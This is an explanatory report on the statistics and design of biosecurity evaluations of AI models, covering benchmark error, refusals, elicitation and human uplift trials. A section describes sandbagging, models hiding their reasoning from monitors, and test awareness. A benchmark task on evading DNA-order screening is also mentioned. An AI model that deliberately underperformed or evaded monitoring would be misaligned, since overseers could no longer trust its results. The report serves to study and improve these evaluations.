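The agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools over several steps, were less conclusive. The checkpoint did well on ABC-Bench, a set of three such tasks, but didn't set a record. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks in designing proteins with specialised AI tools, it refused so often that SecureBio had few complete attempts to judge. The refusals were also hard to classify, because the model would often decline, suggest a safer alternative and then carry on working, sometimes far enough to earn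 marks on the original task. On one ABLE task, it stated a refusal in every run but still scored above zero.

Three SecureBio scientists also questioned the two checkpoints by hand for about 22 hours. They judged the scientific reasoning strong and nuanced, although the model once misread a paper and defended the misreading until an expert pointed out the error.

SecureBio has since tested newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, beat all earlier models on three of the four question sets, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio tested in October and November, improved on the virology and pathogen tests but scored lower on the other two. SecureBio described the changes as mixed, with no distinct step up in biological ability. Some differences between models are only a few points, so it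 matters how far off a score can be.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test are a random sample from a much larger supply of similar questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's score on the sample and the score it would get on the whole supply. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, each marked right or wrong, it is

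$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{322}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so GPT-5.5's 52% becomes a range from 46.5% to 57.5%.

SecureBio's published margin of ±0.3 points is about a tenth of that. It ran the model at least ten times on the same questions, and the margin presumably describes the variation between those runs. Repeating the test reduces the effect of this variation on the average score, but it doesn't measure how the model would do on other questions. If ±0.3 is the standard error over ten runs, the standard error including variation between both runs and questions is still about 2.6 points.

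The appropriate margin depends on the claim. The small margin is enough for the claim that GPT-5.5 beat another model on these 322 questions. The claim that it is better at virology troubleshooting needs the large margin, or something close to it. Part of the error cancels when two models answer the same questions, because a hard set of questions is hard for both. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's virology score was about three points above GPT-6 Astra's. If, for illustration, the two models got different marks on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points for a single run of each, and the three-point lead could easily be luck in the choice of questions. The gap between 52% and the experts' average of about 22% is far too large to be explained by such luck.

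Run-to-run variation raises scores as often as it lowers them, so averaging over repeated runs reduces its effect. The variation can be large on agentic tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 51% on one ABC-Bench task with a standard error of 14 points over ten runs, which implies that scores on single runs ranged from very low to nearly perfect. An evaluator who ran the task only once could have reported a score near either end of that range.

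Averaging runs from one week doesn't reveal changes in the tested system. SecureBio's June report puts GPT-5.5 about nine points below GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% on World Class Biology, or at roughly 59%. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint tested in April had scored 53.2%, about six points less. Counting refusals differently could explain at most about three of those six points. The rest probably comes from differences between the checkpoint and the version used for the later comparison, or from the software around the model.

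Refusals can change even faster. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models over time on BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that tests which biology questions a model refuses. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of harmless or borderline prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%. SecureBio traced the rise to the filters around the model, which blocked less often.

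### Refusals counted as failures

An evaluator who scores refusals as zero will underestimate what the model knows. The table below shows the effect on the score of a hypothetical model that would get 52% of the virology questions right if it refused none, using refusal rates that SecureBio observed. The calculation assumes that the refused questions are neither harder nor easier than the rest.

| Share refused | Where SecureBio saw about this rate | Score with refusals as zero | Standard error if refusals are left out |
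|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | GPT-5.5, virology | 52.0% | 2.8 points |
| 16% | GPT-5.4, World Class Biology | 43.7% | 3.0 points |
| 35% | GPT-5.4, human pathogens | 33.8% | 3.5 points |
| 90% | Claude Opus 4, human pathogens | 5.2% | 8.8 points |

At a refusal rate of 16%, the score falls by about eight points, or three standard errors. At 90%, the score is very low even for a model that would outperform every expert if it answered all the questions.

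How refusals are scored can also change a ranking. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.4 got 57.2% of the questions it answered right, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.5. If refusals count as zero, GPT-5.4 drops to about 48% and GPT-5.5 scores higher.

SecureBio's refusal-corrected score counts only the questions the model answered. This removes the downward bias but can introduce another, because models don't refuse at random. The corrected score is too high if the refused questions are the hard ones and too low if they are the easy ones. In the 16% row, the model's true score could be anywhere from 43.7% (all the refused questions wrong) to 59.7% (all of them right). At a 90% refusal rate, the range covers most of the scale.

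A better solution is to test a model that doesn't refuse. For its later assessments, SecureBio also had "railfree" variants, which have neither filters nor trained refusals. The difference was greatest on a task that tests whether an agent can get past DNA suppliers' order checks. The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused this task outright, so only the railfree variant produced a score. On a task of this kind, railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

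A refusal usually gives the user nothing, so scoring refusals as zero is a fair way to make a first estimate of what an ordinary user gets from the model with its safeguards on. But developers can quickly change how often a model refuses. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological filters off refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

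### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation also makes scores too low, and it is harder to notice than refusals because nothing in the output reveals it. OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, and its safety tests at the lowest settings, which most users get. The capability results are an upper bound only with respect to reasoning effort, because users may later find better tools or prompts.

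The best prompt for one model may also be wrong for the next. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) report that hints about method helped earlier models on the benchmark, while later models did better with a simpler prompt. An evaluator who kept the old prompt to keep scores comparable would have underestimated the newer models.

The software around a model can also affect its score. SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model use tools and work in steps. The score on World Class Biology was about 68% either way. Agents that have to write and correct programs have more to gain from such software.

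A week of access leaves little time to try such variations. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from its newer models, while SecureBio kept control of the method. This arrangement is sensible because the developer knows the model best but also has an interest in the result.

### Leaked answers and saturation

Leaked answers make scores too high. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that a model that has seen a test's questions during training can seem to generalise better than it does, unless the test's owners protect, update or redesign the questions.

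The surest protection against leaked answers is to test models on unpublished facts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI took the answers from 21 unpublished results by seven academics, so they are unlikely to have leaked. The drawback is a small sample. If 21 questions were marked right or wrong, the score of a model that got half of them right would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

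When a benchmark is saturated, the leading models' scores bunch together, which makes the differences between those models look too small. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Scores can bunch together well below 100%, for instance because some questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. Saturation was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old.

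*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares OpenAI's virology test results for its models o1 and o3 with SecureBio's. OpenAI used an early version of the test, with slightly different questions and an easier format in which each question had a single correct answer. Both models scored 59%. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report alone would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

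Expert percentiles saturate even sooner. GPT-5.5's score of 52% on the virology test already put it in the 100th percentile, so GPT-6.2 Astra could not rank any higher with 61%.

### ABC-Bench and its few experts

ABC-Bench shows how much a comparison with experts depends on who the experts are and how they work. In its three tasks, an agent designs pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join into a given sequence, tries to get past suppliers' screening checks, and writes a program that makes a liquid-handling robot join DNA. The robot moves small measured amounts of liquid between containers. Software grades the result and gives partial credit. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. They withheld the prompt for the screening task for safety reasons.

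| Task | Experts | Experts' mean score | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA design | 12 | 33% ± 12% | 100% (Claude Opus 4.6, which refused over half the attempts) |
| Evading suppliers' checks | 13 | 22% ± 7% | 78% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Robot program | 9 | 20% ± 9% | 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Every model outperformed the median expert on every task where it had a usable score. Three models refused the screening task every time, and a fourth refused 90% of the time.

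With 12 experts, overtaking one more person raises a model's percentile by about eight points, and a small gain in score can raise it much more when several experts have similar scores. On DNA design, the Chinese open models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 76% and 75%, each with a standard error of two points, but Qwen3.5 ranked in the 92nd percentile and Kimi K2.5 in the 58th. About four of the twelve experts must have scored almost exactly 75%, so a one-point difference that could be due to chance moved Qwen3.5 past a third of the group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the percentiles can take only a few values.

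The experts probably also scored lower than they could have, which makes the models look better by comparison. They were biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of programming in Python. They had at most five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They would normally design DNA with a dedicated tool or by hand, but here they had to write a program, and some lost marks through coding errors. Liu and colleagues also suspect that feedback after the first task would have led the experts to spend more time checking their work.

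The humans and the models took slightly different tests, in ways that favoured the humans. Graders corrected simple syntax errors in the humans' programs, and the humans' instructions contained more hints than the models' final prompts. The models' lead on the robot task is large enough to hold up despite considerable differences of this kind, but the exact percentiles are not very reliable.

SecureBio's question sets have a similar weakness. Experts often answer only the questions in their own field, so some of the human scores are based on very few answers. On World Class Biology, one expert outscored GPT-5.5 after answering only two questions. SecureBio still reported GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile, which is reasonable.

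#### The check on a real robot

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's program would work in a laboratory. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, then a leading model, and a harmless commercial kit. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's deck, and told it where the materials were. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. If the program failed to load, the assistant passed on only the error message. Sequencing confirmed that the robot joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments.

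This is direct evidence of whether scores predict real-world performance, and benchmarks seldom provide it. The model also succeeded more often in the laboratory than in the simulated test, which revealed an elicitation error. Liu and colleagues think that the model didn't always check its work in simulation, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept sending errors back to it until the program ran. The simulated score therefore understated what the model could do with a little help.

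However, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. Liu and colleagues tried only one model, so they couldn't see whether higher-scoring models did better on the robot. Joining DNA from a kit is also just one routine step, which the assistant had prepared. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the model can write robot programs than that it can carry out biological work from start to finish.

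### Sandbagging and test recognition

All the errors described so far would arise even if models behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test, makes a model's score too low, and a model that sandbagged skilfully could lower its score just enough to stay below a threshold.

Evaluators look for sandbagging partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This check is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

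A model may recognise that it is being tested and still do its best, so recognising a test is different from sandbagging. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation, including reasoning about the test environment. METR worries that further training could teach models to evade monitoring more successfully instead of behaving better. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. An outside group that can test a checkpoint for a week does not have such access.

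Recognizing a test can raise a model's score above its everyday level if the model tries harder, or lower it if the model becomes more cautious. For example, xAI reports that in evaluations its model Grok 4.6 examines the task and its surroundings for signs of the user's intent, and frequently refuses after finding that the stated purpose doesn't fit the materials. Test environments are artificial and may contain more such mismatches than real work does, in which case the test would overstate how often the model refuses real users. In several cyber tests in 2026, models also mistook the real internet for part of a simulation.

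These problems affect low scores much more than high ones. A model can't fake virology knowledge it lacks, so this doubt doesn't apply to GPT-5.5's 52%, provided that the answers hadn't leaked. It does apply to a low score used to rule out a dangerous capability, and weak elicitation and refusals can also make a capable model appear harmless. Further training on the task is a partial check, because if a small amount raises the score sharply, the model probably already had the ability.

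### What developers disclose

A reader can allow for these errors only if the developer describes how it ran the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which capability and which kind of attacker the test concerns, what score would rule a capability in or out, and an example question with an answer.
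- **Construction and grading:** the number and format of the questions, how the developer checked the answer key, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and other means of getting good performance.
- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
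- **Baseline:** who the human participants were, how they worked and what they scored, or a reason for using another comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, how much time people had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen them and confirms this in the report. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well with a thorough account of a bad test.

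Reed and colleagues, two of whom had led the work on STREAM, used it to grade the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available, and all came out before STREAM. For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently, and then all three authors settled disagreements. The companies could object before the grades became final.

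The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added the missing human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. They note that this comparison is also flawed because the virology experts had taken the harder format of the test.

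All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None of the companies printed an example question, fully described its elicitation or said concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The missing elicitation details matter most when a score is low, because readers can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

Incomplete reporting is also common outside biology. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a collection of published benchmark results for AI models in general, finds that 78% of results leave out at least one set-up detail needed to repeat the test. The detail most often missing is the maximum answer length. This matters because a model that reaches the limit before it finishes a hard problem gets the same mark as one that couldn't solve it.

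## Attack plans written by volunteers and graded by experts

Benchmarks test a model without a user, who may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. Planning studies include users and do not require a laboratory. Volunteers play attackers and write plans for obtaining, producing and using a weapon. Some have access to an AI model, while others have only the internet. Specialists then grade the plans, and the difference between the groups' average grades is the uplift. Because the outcome is a written plan, the result depends heavily on the specialists' judgment.

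### The first studies

The American think tank RAND ran one of the first planning studies with a control group, using models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the study's 15 "cells" of three researchers. Twelve were red cells, each meant to combine a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. RAND wrote four scenarios and gave each to three red cells. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one also had a model that RAND calls LLM A, and one had LLM B. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

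Four biologists graded the plans for biological feasibility and four security specialists graded them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{b \times o}$, which limits how much a high operational score can offset a low biological one. One cell with 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology scored 2.37 overall.

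The eight red cells with a model averaged 3.30 and the four without averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64% of such studies (p = 0.64). No plan earned a satisfactory grade.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning a biological attack. Twelve plans are too few to support such a firm conclusion. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit. RAND puts the smallest change it could have detected at about one point, but a true effect of that size would have reached significance only about half the time.

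The scores of the three remaining cells depended heavily on their members' backgrounds. Two cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 in a scenario where the red cells scored between 2.37 and 3.57. A cell of people skilled with language models scored 5.24, the highest in the study, but its chat logs suggest that this was mainly due to careful reading of academic papers. The models' safeguards also limited the help they gave. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines, so the study is weak evidence about what the same models could do without safeguards.

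OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study that removed this obstacle for its expert participants. The study included 50 experts, who were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version.

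Each participant completed five tasks, one for each stage from idea to release, in a session of up to five hours. The tasks concerned different biological agents, so nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. A specialist, who didn't know which participants had access to GPT-4, graded the answers from 1 to 10 against a rubric, and a second confirmed the grades.

GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The experts also had a version of the model that refused fewer questions, so their larger gains don't show that expertise helps people use a model. OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

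### The dispute over the correction

That last statement depends on a Bonferroni correction. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the 5% level on data with no real effects can expect one false positive. The correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures, in five tasks, for two kinds of participant, for a total of 50 comparisons. Correcting for all of them would lower the significance threshold for each from p < 0.05 to p < 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and therefore made no correction.

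Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that total accuracy was the obvious thing to test. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated hypotheses, whereas this study had one clear question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He also noted that on all five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this with tossing five tails in a row, a 1 in 32 chance. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it.

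Marcus has a good case on the main test if total accuracy was chosen as the outcome before the results were in. His other arguments are weaker. The same experts did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent like coin tosses, and a group that happened to be slightly better would tend to lead on every task. The four-to-one result could also easily be luck. If five of the 50 experts were going to reach the score whatever tools they had, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

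OpenAI doubted that statistical significance was the right standard. Most of the usual methods guard against false positives, but in a test for dangerous capabilities a false negative may do far more harm. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. The fairest reading of the study is that GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, and that 25 people per group were too few to measure by how much.

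### Plans written with Claude

Planning studies were still rare in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

Anthropic ran that trial for Claude Opus 4 and described it in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

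The control group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports these results as ratios to the control group's average, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that the risk would be acceptable at ratios up to 2.8. Opus 4 was below that limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out a dangerous level of uplift, and released it with stricter safeguards. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical mistakes.

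For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic instead asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in biological weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus already described in print. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", mistakes that would each ruin the procedure. Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. All had 16 hours. Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times as an agent, without a biologist.

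The Mythos Preview group earned 0.64 of the available points on average, against 0.37 for the control group. (*Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the system card, gives the control group's score as 0.27, which would raise the ratio between the groups from 1.7 to 2.4.) Mythos Preview's users averaged 4.3 critical failures, and even the best protocol had two, while Anthropic's benchmark for a notable capability was fewer than 1.8. The model's users therefore wrote much better protocols than the control group, but all of their protocols would still have failed by the rubric's standards.

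The results for the older models suggest that groups of this size give imprecise estimates. Users of Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 of an earlier group using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. This small change in conditions, or chance differences between the participants, may have been enough to reverse the expected order.

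In another trial, ten biologists each used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The trial had no control group, so the graders could only give their opinion of how much the model had helped.

Anthropic gave a similar task to five three-person teams for its later model Claude Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Another exercise concerned a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them experts in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with a specialist in language models. Two of the microbiologists' teams beat all three of the plant disease experts' teams.

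Anthropic takes this result as a sign that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is compatible with that, since among six equally good teams the generalists would take the top two places one time in five. But the result would not be very surprising even if the specialists still had a modest advantage. No team did the exercise without the model, so the exercise does not show how large the specialists' advantage normally is. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for the later Mythos 5.1, has encouraged the company to scale up its evaluations with people.

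### Amazon's study of 527 non-experts

Amazon ran a much larger study, published in July 2026, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set out criteria for material uplift and then applied them to an unreleased model. One set of criteria defines who counts as a non-expert:

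| Domain | Minimum background | Maximum background |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Radiological | One completed college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished major in physics or a related field, with relevant courses |
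| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Gupta and colleagues excluded people below the minimum on the assumption that they could not act on a model's advice, and people above the maximum on the assumption that they could already plan an attack without a model. Anthropic's virus trial is evidence against the second assumption. Its participants had doctorates in biology, yet none produced a complete protocol, and those with a model did considerably better than those without one. By excluding trained people, Gupta and colleagues may have left out some of those a model would help most.

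Amazon invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 provided usable plans, although the group sizes for the four domains add up to 531. Each participant received a profile of an attacker to imitate, a weapon, a target and a budget, which was $7,500 in most domains and $75,000 in the nuclear one. The goal was to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear scenario, to obtain and smuggle material. Because Amazon chose the weapon and the target, the study doesn't measure whether the model would help an attacker choose them.

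#### Generative and revisionist uplift

In each domain, Amazon divided the participants into three groups of between 35 and 49 people:

- Group A wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- Group B wrote a plan without the model and took no part in the second day.
- Group C wrote a plan with the model on the first day and took no part in the second.

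This design gives two measures of uplift. Generative uplift is the benefit of having the model when writing a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift is the benefit of using it to improve an existing plan. If $\bar{y}$ is a group's average grade on some measure, and A1 and A2 are Group A's plans on the first and second day, then

$$U_{\text{generative}} = \bar{y}_{C} - \bar{y}_{A1+B} \qquad\qquad U_{\text{revisionist}} = \bar{y}_{A2} - \bar{y}_{A1}$$

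In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions on the two measures. A study that used only one measure could therefore miss a risk, or miss that the model makes some plans worse.

The comparison for revisionist uplift doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of extra time. On the second day, Group A had both the model and four more hours, and nobody revised a plan without the model. A second look would probably have improved many plans anyway, so not all of a gain can count as uplift. A separate group that spent the second day with only a search engine would have shown how much plans improve without the model.

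#### The grading panels

Amazon used 67 specialists, divided into technical and operational panels. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether the participant had used the model. Facilitators had removed remarks that would have revealed this. The technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each step on 11-point scales and estimated the step's chance of success. The operational experts estimated how likely the attacker was to be caught at each step and how likely they were to carry out the step's non-scientific parts. Both panels also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and the chance that it would cause the intended casualties.

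Material uplift requires a difference on at least one of these measures that is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10% of the measure's range (10 percentage points for a probability). Both the generative and the revisionist comparison have to pass. The rule is strict for any single measure, because a true gain of exactly 10% would be measured as less than 10% about half the time, but a model has more than one chance to pass because there are many measures.

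#### Why only the radiological plans showed material uplift

| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

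The expert-level ratings are the specialists' judgements of the scientific instruction the model gave. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold at 10%, and the model passed it in every domain. Unlike material uplift, these ratings involve no comparison with people who had only a search engine. In the chemical domain, 69% of the ratings were expert-level or better, but the plans were technically no better than those written without the model. The participants may have been able to find equally good chemistry online, or may have failed to use what the model told them.

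In the radiological domain, people who wrote plans with the model from the start did significantly better on technical measures. It is still unclear why the model helped most in this domain, and Gupta and colleagues recommend investigating it. The single "yes" in the table also simplifies this result, because their rule requires both kinds of uplift, but they describe the radiological uplift as mainly generative. On average, the technical experts gave radiological plans written from scratch with the model a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for revised plans.

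Chemical plans showed some revisionist uplift on operational measures, close to the threshold. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. For biology, this means the study found no gain large and consistent enough to meet its rule for material uplift. The result does not rule out a smaller gain, or a larger one for people with more training.

### How far the graders agreed

Random disagreement between graders mostly averages out over many plans, but shared strictness or leniency does not. If the same graders take a point off every plan, the difference between two groups' average scores stays the same, but every score moves closer to or further from a fixed threshold.

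Mouton and colleagues report that RAND's eight graders mostly agreed from the start. The graders then met for two days, and those who had given each plan its lowest and highest scores explained why before everyone graded it again. Scores fell by an average of more than 0.50 points, more than twice the 0.22-point difference between cells with and without a model. Only four graders assessed the winning cell's plan, and they did so without this discussion, so its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated.

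Amazon called in a third grader when two graders on the same panel differed by at least 30 percentage points on a probability, or 3 points on an 11-point scale. Large disagreements can still go unreviewed under this rule. If one expert gives a biological plan a 5% chance of causing mass casualties and another gives it 30%, the average is 17.5% and no third grader is called in, even though the threshold for that measure is 4%. Gupta and colleagues report no overall statistic for how well the graders agreed.

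Amazon's two panels often disagreed with each other as well. For biological plans, the technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average and the operational experts at 19.6%. The specialists may have been judging different obstacles, but both were supposed to be estimating the chance that the whole plan would work. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold. The average of the two panels, about 11%, would have been well above it. (Biological plans would still have missed the separate threshold for delivery.)

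Rubrics can also treat the same mistake differently. OpenAI's graders gave no credit for later steps in a section if a participant had missed an early one, because the early mistake would have stopped the work. As Walsh points out, a participant who made one early error but got everything else right could score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. Amazon told its graders to judge each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. If a plan has five steps and only the first is wrong, it might get almost no credit under OpenAI's rule and four-fifths of the credit under Amazon's.

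The first rule better reflects the chance of success for an attacker who can't correct mistakes, while the second gives more information about where a model helps. An attacker who can try again falls somewhere between the two rules. Average grades from the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable, even when converted to the same scale.

### Good plans and real danger

A written plan covers more of the chain of harm than the Virology Capabilities Test does. It can include acquisition, scale-up and release, leaving out only a real intention to cause harm, but it covers these steps only on paper. OpenAI was surprised by how easily its participants could find dangerous biological information online, yet biological attacks have been very rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database in which 36 of 209,706 attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon. This suggests that most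 would-be attackers lack something other than information, such as laboratory skill or materials. But attacks may also be rare because few people want to carry them out, in which case better information could still matter for those few.

A plan's grade also partly reflects how it is written. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 gave longer answers, but could not tell whether they knew more or had just written more down. Newer models raise a bigger problem because they can write the whole plan themselves, so a good protocol is poor evidence that the person who submitted it understands it or would know what to do if a step failed. In Anthropic's virus trial, Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the average of 4.3 for biologists who used it.

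Low grades are hard to interpret too. Mouton and colleagues suggest that RAND's participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or that the study's design prevented realistic plans. A volunteer with two days and no real motive may give up on a problem that an attacker would work on for months. Planning studies are therefore better at showing that a model helps with planning than at showing that it couldn't help with an attack.

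Nobody has tested whether the graded attack plans would work, because carrying them out would be a crime. Gupta and colleagues accept that their experts' probabilities are projections, and Anthropic warns that a significant gap would remain between even a protocol with a perfect score and its successful execution. It is therefore unknown whether plans with higher grades would succeed more often, or how much more often.

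Researchers could use a harmless laboratory procedure to test whether expert grades predict which protocols work. Volunteers would write protocols for the procedure, specialists would grade them with the same kind of rubric, and technicians would follow each one exactly. If protocols in which the graders found fewer critical failures worked more often, the grades would deserve more trust. The test would provide little evidence about grades for acquisition or release, which have no harmless equivalent that anyone can carry out in full. Trials in which volunteers do the laboratory work themselves remove the need to guess whether a written protocol would work.

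### How the threshold and the comparison group decide the result

Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 is a good example of how much a verdict can depend on choices made outside the model. The group with Opus 4 scored 63%, and Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was a ratio of 2.8. The table shows what happens to the ratio under different assumptions:

| Comparison | Ratio | Result against the limit of 2.8 |
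|---|---|---|
| Internet-only group at 25%, as measured | 2.5 | Below |
| Internet-only group at 22% | 2.9 | Above |
| Every grade ten points lower (53% against 15%) | 3.5 | Above |
| People using Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model | About 1.7 | Below |

A control group of eight to ten people could easily have scored three points lower by chance. Stricter grading that lowered every score by the same amount would also have raised the ratio, because the same deduction is a larger share of a small score. The difference would have stayed at 38 percentage points.

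Another problem was that no result for Opus 4 could have reached Anthropic's upper threshold. Anthropic would have treated either a ratio of 5 or a gain of 80 percentage points as evidence of significant additional risk. Because the control group scored 25%, a perfect score would have produced a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 75 points. Evaluators who fix a threshold in advance should also check that a sufficiently capable model could reach it.

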